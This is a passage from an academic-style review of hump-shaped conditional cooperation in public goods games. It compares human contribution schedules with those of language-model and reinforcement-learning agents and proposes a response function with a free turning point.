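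A contribution schedule measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Bin Tareaf included a short description of each agent's character in its prompt. Presenting the same description as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21 percentage points of the endowment.

Contributions decline in some groups of larger commercial models. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in groups of ten with an MPCR of 0.3. Players carried their earnings forward and chose what share of their wealth to contribute in each of ten rounds. Contributions typically began at about 55% of their wealth and then fell, by about three percentage points per round in the baseline condition. Including one simple bot that always gave everything was enough to halt the decline, and with two bots contributions rose.

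Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for the falling side of a hump, because the agents stated before each decision what they expected the others to give. With bots in the group, the agents gave about four percentage points less, relative to their own expectations, than without bots. Hu and colleagues call this strategic free-riding.

The same result could come from an ordinary self-serving bias. An agent that always gives 80% of what it expects from others will give 32% when it expects 40%, and 48% when it expects 60%. Its shortfall grows from 8 to 12 percentage points even though its contribution rises by half. Testing for a hump in these data would require checking whether contributions themselves fall once an agent expects more than a certain amount. In one exception, with two bots present and individual contributions visible to everyone, GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected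 others to give.

### Reasoning models and instructions to win

Some of the disagreement over how cooperatively language models behave is about reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game. Each unit contributed returned a total of 1.6 units to the group, as in the Zurich experiment. In each round the agents also chose between two groups, one in which members could pay to reward or punish each other and one in which they could not.

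Among the models without this kind of training, Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and 69% of the time it gave 5 or fewer. In one of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that others had given about 10 tokens and that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is a free rider's argument, since it would be just as valid if the others had given 2, although the behaviour resembles the falling side of a hump.

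Two other reasoning models, o1-preview and a version of o3-mini set to reason at length, swung between cooperation and free riding. A tent schedule would not explain the swings, because if a group of identical tent players starts with high contributions, those contributions drop below the turning point in one round and then stay constant. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford to run each of these two models only once, so the swings may not be typical. They ran all the models in early 2025.

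*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. One was a three-player public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5, in which each player either contributed or did not. When the agents played only once, all the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated at all often, and even it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

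The prompt, however, told every agent to maximise its own points. In a one-shot game, only one answer is correct under that instruction, so the result shows that the models can find it but gives little evidence of how they would treat a generous partner without the instruction. When the agents played repeatedly with the same partners, they achieved on average 59% of the possible gains from cooperation across the four games. Agents with a selfish goal can cooperate in this way, called instrumental reciprocity, because it earns them more points.

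A three-player game with two choices can still show a crude hump, in which an agent contributes after one of the other two has contributed but keeps its money after both have. Tewolde and colleagues calculated how often each model cooperated after each of its partners' possible moves. They used the results to judge whether models forgive or exploit, but the same figures could be checked for this pattern.

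Models that are not told to win vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt shown in the paper contains the rules, the payoffs and the history, but no goal.

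Models that look similar in earlier rounds differ in the final one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds, stayed above 54% until the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, when its partner could no longer respond. Gemini's pattern suggests that it cooperated for the sake of future returns. Claude's is harder to interpret. As Affonso acknowledges, a model may keep cooperating simply because it doesn't reason backwards from the end.

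Instructions can override a model's usual behavior almost completely. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models generate strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then paired the strategies with one another. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other, while its aggressive strategies cooperated with the cooperative ones less than 3% of the time. For Claude 4.6, the corresponding figures were 99% and 30%. A schedule measured under one set of instructions therefore can't represent the model in general.

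### Responses to several levels of cooperation

Some experiments with two-choice games vary how often an agent's opponent cooperates. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three early models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Raising that probability in steps gives something like a contribution schedule, with the frequency of cooperation in place of the amount contributed. The models' responses were nonlinear and differed most when opponents cooperated more than half the time. One model became markedly more cooperative above that point, whereas a hump-shaped cooperator would become less cooperative.

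A network offers another way to do this, because any number of an agent's several neighbours may cooperate. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large experiment in which people had played the prisoner's dilemma on networks. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours and chose a single action towards all of them. The researchers compared nine downloadable models with the human data and studied the closest match, a version of Llama 4, in detail.

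Overall cooperation among the model's agents fell early and then levelled off, much as it did among people, but the agents differed less from one another. People in the four-neighbour version cooperated 36.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals. The model's agents averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

As more of their neighbours cooperated, people became steadily more likely to cooperate, whereas agents in the same network that had just defected became less likely to do so.

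The payoffs may explain the agents' behavior. A cooperator earned 7 units from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earned 10, while both earned nothing from a defecting neighbour. Each cooperating neighbour therefore added 3 units to the gain from defecting. Unlike in the linear public goods game, an agent that cares about its own earnings had more reason to defect when more of its neighbours cooperated. But people faced the same payoffs and responded in the opposite way, so the payoffs can't explain why the agents and people differed.

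A response that only falls as others contribute more resembles the counter conditional cooperation that Allen and colleagues found in Mozambique, and it is also not a hump. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues note that the agents' response curves were often far from straight, so a closer look at individual curves could still reveal a rise followed by a fall.

The lack of variety between agents is a problem for simulating human groups. About one person in ten is a hump-shaped contributor, whereas copies of one model mostly repeat one pattern. Two ways of adding randomness have been tested, and neither creates a minority with its own contribution schedule. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose at random, the simulation matched people better in some respects, but agents that had just defected still responded in the wrong direction. Teo found that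 raising the temperature only spreads a model's answers around a single typical value.

### When other people may be using AI

Language models can also affect cooperation between people who don't use them. In their main experiment, Atella-Suri and Kube had 241 people play the standard public goods game online in April 2026. They told 81 of them that nobody in their game was allowed to consult AI. Another 80 were not allowed to use AI but were told, truthfully, that some of the other members might. The remaining 80 were allowed to use it.

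People contributed an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22%. (The paper's figure of 29% is the gap as a share of the lower amount.) A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

Participants also filled in a contribution table, and the mix of types differed little between the groups. Conditional cooperators made up 73% of the group without AI and 80% of the group whose partners might use it, while free riders made up 12% and 13%. Everyone else, about 12 people in the first group and 6 in the second, was placed in a single category. This category would include most hump-shaped contributors, although someone whose contributions fell only when others gave a lot could be classified as a conditional cooperator.

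The conditional cooperators responded less strongly when others might use AI. Their contributions rose by 0.14 tokens less for each token that the others gave, which adds up to 2.8 tokens over the whole table. They may have matched the others' contributions a little less at every level, or some may have held back only when the others gave a lot. The published slopes fit both explanations, so the individual tables would be needed to tell which is right.

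Lower expectations explain little of the fall in contributions. Participants expected the others to give 7.28 tokens when some members might use AI and 7.79 when nobody could, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even someone who matched expectations exactly would give only half a token less, but contributions fell by more than two. The amount participants thought others would consider appropriate fell further, from 8.64 tokens without AI to 6.61 when some members might use it. Participants also felt less close to their group. Atella-Suri and Kube measured these beliefs and feelings after the contributions, so they can't tell whether the weaker norm led people to give less or people who had given less adjusted their view of the norm.

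## What a model of a reciprocal agent must be able to represent

A reciprocal agent is an artificial agent whose cooperation depends on how much others cooperate. Researchers build such agents to simulate people, predict what a human partner will do, or cooperate well, and the hump matters differently for each purpose.

A simulation of people has to reproduce the mix of contribution schedules in the population it represents, including the minority whose giving falls, whatever the reason. An agent that predicts a partner's contributions has to infer which schedule that partner follows, so the schedules it considers must include falling ones.

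An agent that only has to cooperate well does not need a hump-shaped response. In the linear game, every token it withholds lowers the group's total payoff by 0.6 tokens. But if a project needs 40 tokens and the other three members have already supplied 42, another token achieves nothing, and an agent that gives less to generous partners keeps more of its endowment without making anyone worse off. Otsubo and colleagues found that the hump could help or harm cooperation, depending partly on group size. A designer who knows what the project needs can use that to calculate the turning point, instead of copying the human one at half the endowment.

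The purposes overlap when the agent's partners are people, because cooperating well with a hump-shaped partner depends on knowing where that partner turns.

### Three probes that tell the types apart

Suppose an agent has to infer a partner's schedule from what the partner gives. No matter how many rounds it observes, it can't distinguish a tent player from a perfect conditional cooperator if the averages the partner responds to never exceed 10 tokens, or from a free rider if those averages are always 0 or 20.

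Probes at averages of 0, 10 and 20 are enough to separate these types. The tent player gives 0, 10 and 0, the perfect conditional cooperator 0, 10 and 20, and the free rider 0, 0 and 0. The table also includes probes at 5 and 15, and three other schedules.

| Schedule | Others average 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect conditional cooperator | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
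| Tent | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Matches up to 10, then stays at 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Matches up to 5, then falls to 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches up to 15, then falls to 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

With only three probes, the small hump that peaks at 5 looks like a free rider, and the late hump that peaks at 15 looks like someone who levels off at 10. The five probes together distinguish all six schedules.

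An agent that has seen a partner respond only to low averages can use how common each type is to estimate the partner's type. With idealized schedules and the shares in Thöni and Volk's pool, a partner who has matched every average up to 10 still has a 14% chance of being a tent player. When the others average 20, this partner's expected contribution is about 17 tokens, but the partner will give either 20 or nothing.

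In a group of four, one agent cannot test alone how a partner responds when the others all give 20. If everyone is giving 10 and the agent raises its contribution to 20, a partner sees the others average only 13.3. A perfect conditional cooperator then gives 13.3, and a player with a tent-shaped response gives 6.7. The increase costs the agent 6 tokens that round.

Bin Tareaf used the same principle to study bargaining by language models. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Because the same model normally plays both roles, the responder may never see the offers that would reveal its rule. Bin Tareaf presented responders with nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, twenty times each. In one version, a responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. One of the twelve models put its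 threshold at 40. Two moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had one. An overall rejection rate would not have distinguished these cases.

### Tit-for-tat and the single slope

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. In a game with two players and two actions, it has one response to cooperation and one to defection. A rule with only two responses can't both rise and fall, so it can't describe a hump.

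Using only two entries from a contribution table can also misclassify other types. Of the 78 online workers who looked selfish in Eichenseer and Moser's two-action game, their full contribution tables classified only 27 as free riders and 44 as conditional cooperators.

A graded version of tit-for-tat copies the partner's last contribution. It can match a conditional cooperator at any contribution level, but it does badly with a tent player if both start with high contributions. The table shows results for these two strategies in a two-player linear game with an MPCR of 0.8, where both open with the same contribution.

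| Both open with | Both settle at | Each then earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 16 | 4 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

If both open with 20 tokens, the tent player gives nothing in the second round. The agent copies that in the third, and neither gives anything again. An agent that could represent the turning point would give 10 tokens, and the pair would earn 26 each. The agent's own response pattern would not need to be hump-shaped.

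A single reciprocity slope cannot represent a hump. A straight line fitted to all 21 rows of a tent schedule is flat, so it misses both the rise and the fall. A line fitted only to averages up to 10 has a slope of 1 and predicts a contribution of 20 tokens when the others give everything, although the tent player then gives nothing.

Some recent learning agents still choose between two ways of behaving. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent to learn a cooperative and a defecting policy at the same time. A neural network predicts how the partner will respond to each move the agent could make. The cooperative policy takes what the agent expects to earn and adds what it would expect to earn in the partner's position, while the defecting policy subtracts that second amount. The agent switches between the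 policies according to how cooperative the partner has been. In repeated two-player games, one such agent could lead ordinary learning agents to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting.

The switching rule doesn't produce the declining side of the hump, because more cooperation from the partner favors the cooperative policy. But the network that predicts the partner could learn a hump, since its predictions don't have to rise with the agent's own cooperation. The agent could then recognize hump-shaped cooperation in a partner without behaving that way itself. Morri and colleagues leave groups of more than two for later work, partly because in a pair it is clear who defected and whom to punish.

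Designers can also exclude the hump through their choice of training partners. In the reciprocity environments of *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training and testing learning agents, partners remember a limited number of past rounds and adjust their cooperation through the function tanh(κx). This curve rises steeply, then levels off, but never falls, so an algorithm can do well there without meeting a partner who gives less to a generous player.

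### Agents rewarded for equality

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adds Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to that reward. The agents act in a simple video-game world where rewards arrive at different times, so each agent compares its running total with the others' totals, giving older rewards less weight. It loses reward when its total is lower than theirs, which the researchers liken to envy, and when it is higher, which they liken to guilt.

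In one game, Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns nothing, and ordinary learning agents fail to cooperate. Groups with the guilt penalty learned to cooperate, with two agents regularly doing a lot of cleaning, but only if enough of the group had the penalty. In another game, Harvest, ap trees stop regrowing fruit if agents pick it too fast. A single agent with the envy penalty could sustain the supply by fining the others. Hughes and colleagues call the guilty agents "quite exploitable" and note that the designer also has to choose the mix of agents.

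With fixed weights, these penalties can't produce a hump in the linear game, because they lead an agent either to match the others or to give nothing. In Cleanup, an agent might clean less as others clean more, because further cleaning stops helping once the river is clean enough. Having two regular cleaners is consistent with this, but it could also mean that the agents settled into fixed roles during training. One could test this by varying how much four of the agents clean and recording how the fifth responds.

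Later versions change the reward without adding a turning point. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others' rewards with concern for equality in a single formula, and applied it to expected future rewards. Their agents earned more in total than inequity-averse ones, and shared it more equally, in both Cleanup and Harvest. In the linear game, when the others each give x, an agent with this reward would try to keep its own earnings at a fixed multiple, k, of what each of the others earns:

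20 + 1.2x − 0.6g = k × (20 + 0.2x + 0.4g).

Solving for the agent's contribution gives

g = [20 × (1 − k) + (1.2 − 0.2k) × x] / (0.6 + 0.4k).

If k is 1, the agent matches the others exactly. For any k below 6, the formula gives a rising straight line, and the agent contributes zero wherever the line is negative. For larger k, the agent never contributes anything.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found that rewarding equal earnings can encourage defection when the agents' circumstances differ. In their example, two prisoners face the same dilemma, but one serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, that prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If the disadvantaged prisoner defects instead, the gap narrows from five years to two.

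Demir and colleagues scale each agent's rewards between the lowest and highest it has experienced, which helped agents learn to cooperate faster in unequal games. In the standard linear game, everyone's earnings can range from 8 to 44 tokens, so this scaling just divides every gap in earnings by 36. That changes how much inequality matters, but an agent still either matches others' contributions or gives nothing.

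### Agents rewarded for imitation

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for being as cooperative as a leader. The leader, called an innovator, learns to maximize its own reward. The other agents, called imitators, lose reward in proportion to the squared difference between their "niceness" and the leader's. Niceness can be a simple measure, such as how much waste an agent has recently cleared, or an estimate, learned during training, of how much an agent's actions help another.

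In Cleanup, a leader with four imitators began making regular trips to clean the river, and the imitators joined in. The leader had a selfish reason to clean, because the imitators would also slack off if it did. When the researchers put copies of the trained leader together without imitators and continued training, the copies soon became more selfish.

In the linear game, if niceness is the number of tokens given, this penalty works like the one for giving less than a matching norm requires. The imitator gives a fixed number of tokens fewer than the leader, or nothing if the leader gives less than that number. To get a hump, the designer would have to change the target from the leader's contribution to an amount that rises with that contribution up to a turning point and then falls.

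Eccles and colleagues propose a different extension, in which several imitators adapt to one another. They think this conformity may better describe people in public goods games. It might reproduce the behavior of the majority, but it also predicts that people give more when others do.

### Agents that learn from their own earnings

An agent can look like a conditional cooperator without observing what anyone else does or earns. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players whose only inputs are their own last contribution and payoff. Each player has a planned contribution and an aspiration level, above which a payoff counts as satisfying. A satisfying payoff raises the planned contribution if the last contribution was high and lowers it if the last contribution was low. A disappointing payoff has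 the opposite effect.

The table applies this rule to a player in the standard four-person game who had planned to give 10 tokens. Actual contributions vary randomly around the plan, so the player gives 10 in one column and 2 in the other. The aspiration level is 18 tokens and a contribution of at least 6 counts as high, as in one of Ezaki and colleagues' simulations.

| Others averaged | New plan after giving 10 | New plan after giving 2 |
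|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 5.4 |

When the others are generous, the player earns more, which reinforces whatever the player has just done. Across many simulated players and rounds, contributions rose with what the others had given. Players who had just cooperated gave more when the others had been generous, while those who had just defected gave about the same or slightly less. Ezaki and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

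The falling response in the last column depends on the player's own previous contribution, so it isn't a hump. Combined data could still show a hump if players who had just given little were especially common in groups where the others gave a lot.

In Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, participants played a four-person public goods game for 20 rounds and did not show this falling response. On average, they gave more after others had given more, whether their own last contribution had been high or low. Learning rules described their contributions about as well as a rule based on their own and others' last contributions. However, in the best-fitting version of Ezaki's rule, the aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so every outcome would have satisfied participants and reinforced what they had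 just done. Horita and colleagues combined all participants' decisions, so they could have missed a minority whose responses were hump-shaped.

Some agents learn a hump by themselves. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation and updates it after every round. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours, and the table has a separate row for each number of cooperators in the neighbourhood. The paper reports that earlier studies found such agents cooperating in cooperative neighbourhoods but defecting in the most cooperative ones, where exploiting others gave a higher payoff.

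A separate row for each level of cooperation allows a response to rise and then fall, which a single slope does not. But these agents learned the hump because it earned them more in repeated play. In a one-shot linear game, where giving nothing always earns the most, agents with the same motive would free ride.

### A response function with a free turning point

A table for every person needs a lot of data. A more compact option is to let the slope change once:

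g = a + b × min(x, t) − d × max(x − t, 0),

with contributions limited to between 0 and 20. Here a is what the person gives when the others give nothing, b is how steeply the contribution rises up to the turning point t, and d is how steeply it falls after that.

| Schedule | a | b | t | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 20 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Perfect conditional cooperator | 0 | 1 | 20 | any |
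| Matches up to 10, then stays at 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Tent | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator who thinks tokens above 40 are wasted | 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

A straight line has only the parameters a and b. Researchers can estimate t and d only from situations in which the others give more than t. Ordinary groups seldom give that much, so their data will often leave both parameters undetermined. Starting some groups at 16 or 20 tokens, or including scripted players who give everything, would supply the missing observations.

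A simulation should also draw each member's schedule from a mixture of types instead of giving everyone the average one. If everyone in Thöni and Volk's pool who fitted a type followed its idealized schedule, the average contribution would be about 8 tokens when the others average 10, and 14 when they average 20. A simulated group of four people with this average schedule would contain no free riders, unconditional cooperators or hump-shaped contributors. In the experiments with copies of one language model, raising the randomness of its answers didn't solve this problem either.

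Types of agent can affect one another in unexpected ways, so testing each type separately isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues mixed their learning agents with players who cooperated only if at least three players in their neighbourhood had done so. The learning agents alone cooperated about 47% of the time. Adding threshold players raised cooperation until they made up about 30% of the population, and adding more lowered it. In another version, every player followed the threshold rule with a certain probability and otherwise relied on learning. Cooperation dropped abruptly from 75% to 25% when that probability passed about 33%, and disappeared at about 41%. A test of hump-shaped cooperators should likewise vary how many of them are in a group and whom they play with.

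A person's contribution can drop for reasons other than a hump-shaped response to what others give. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They classified 21.4% as "Switchers", who often changed between cooperating and defecting and responded only weakly to what others gave. The share was 41% in seven-round games and zero in 30-round games. In a short game, a model with a free turning point could mistake some Switchers for hump-shaped contributors. One can tell them apart by looking at what the others gave just before each drop. A hump-shaped contributor should cut back mainly after the others have been generous, whereas a Switcher may do so at any time.

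### Whether a 10% minority merits the extra parameters

A model of the standard ten-round game often doesn't need two more parameters to represent hump-shaped cooperators. They make up one person in ten, some of them are confused, and an average schedule without a hump reproduced most of the decline in contributions in Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations.

Leaving out the hump causes larger errors when cooperation is high. A model that treats every tent player as a perfect conditional cooperator predicts their contributions correctly when the others give an average of up to 10 tokens, but overestimates each one by 20 tokens when the others give everything. If 10% of the population are tent players, that is an average error of 2 tokens per person, and about 34% of random groups of four would include at least one tent player. The simpler model is therefore least accurate at the high contribution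 levels that a designer trying to increase cooperation wants to reach.

Hausladen and colleagues think it is reasonable to leave out a type that covers only a small share of participants, because a few observations don't provide enough structure to model. But whether a type can be modeled depends on the number of people as well as the percentage. Six Zurich students are too few to estimate how turning points vary, but 10.4% of the 7,107 people in Thöni and Volk's pool is about 740.

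The hump can also disappear during the analysis. Hausladen and colleagues correctly describe the 10.4% as the share of hump-shaped contributors in their text, but their table comparing samples lists it as the share of full contributors. For their own sample, they assigned these broad types from first-round contributions and classed anyone who gave between 10% and 90% of the endowment as a conditional cooperator, so a hump-shaped contributor who opened with 9 of 20 tokens would be in that group.

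Someone who gives 20 tokens and gets nothing back loses the same amount whether the other person misread the payoffs or meant to exploit them. But the reason matters when applying the model to a new setting. No clear hump appeared in the East Anglia experiment, where the screen showed the value of every token. A model of people using a similar display should therefore allow the share of hump-shaped contributors to be close to zero instead of fixing it at 10%.
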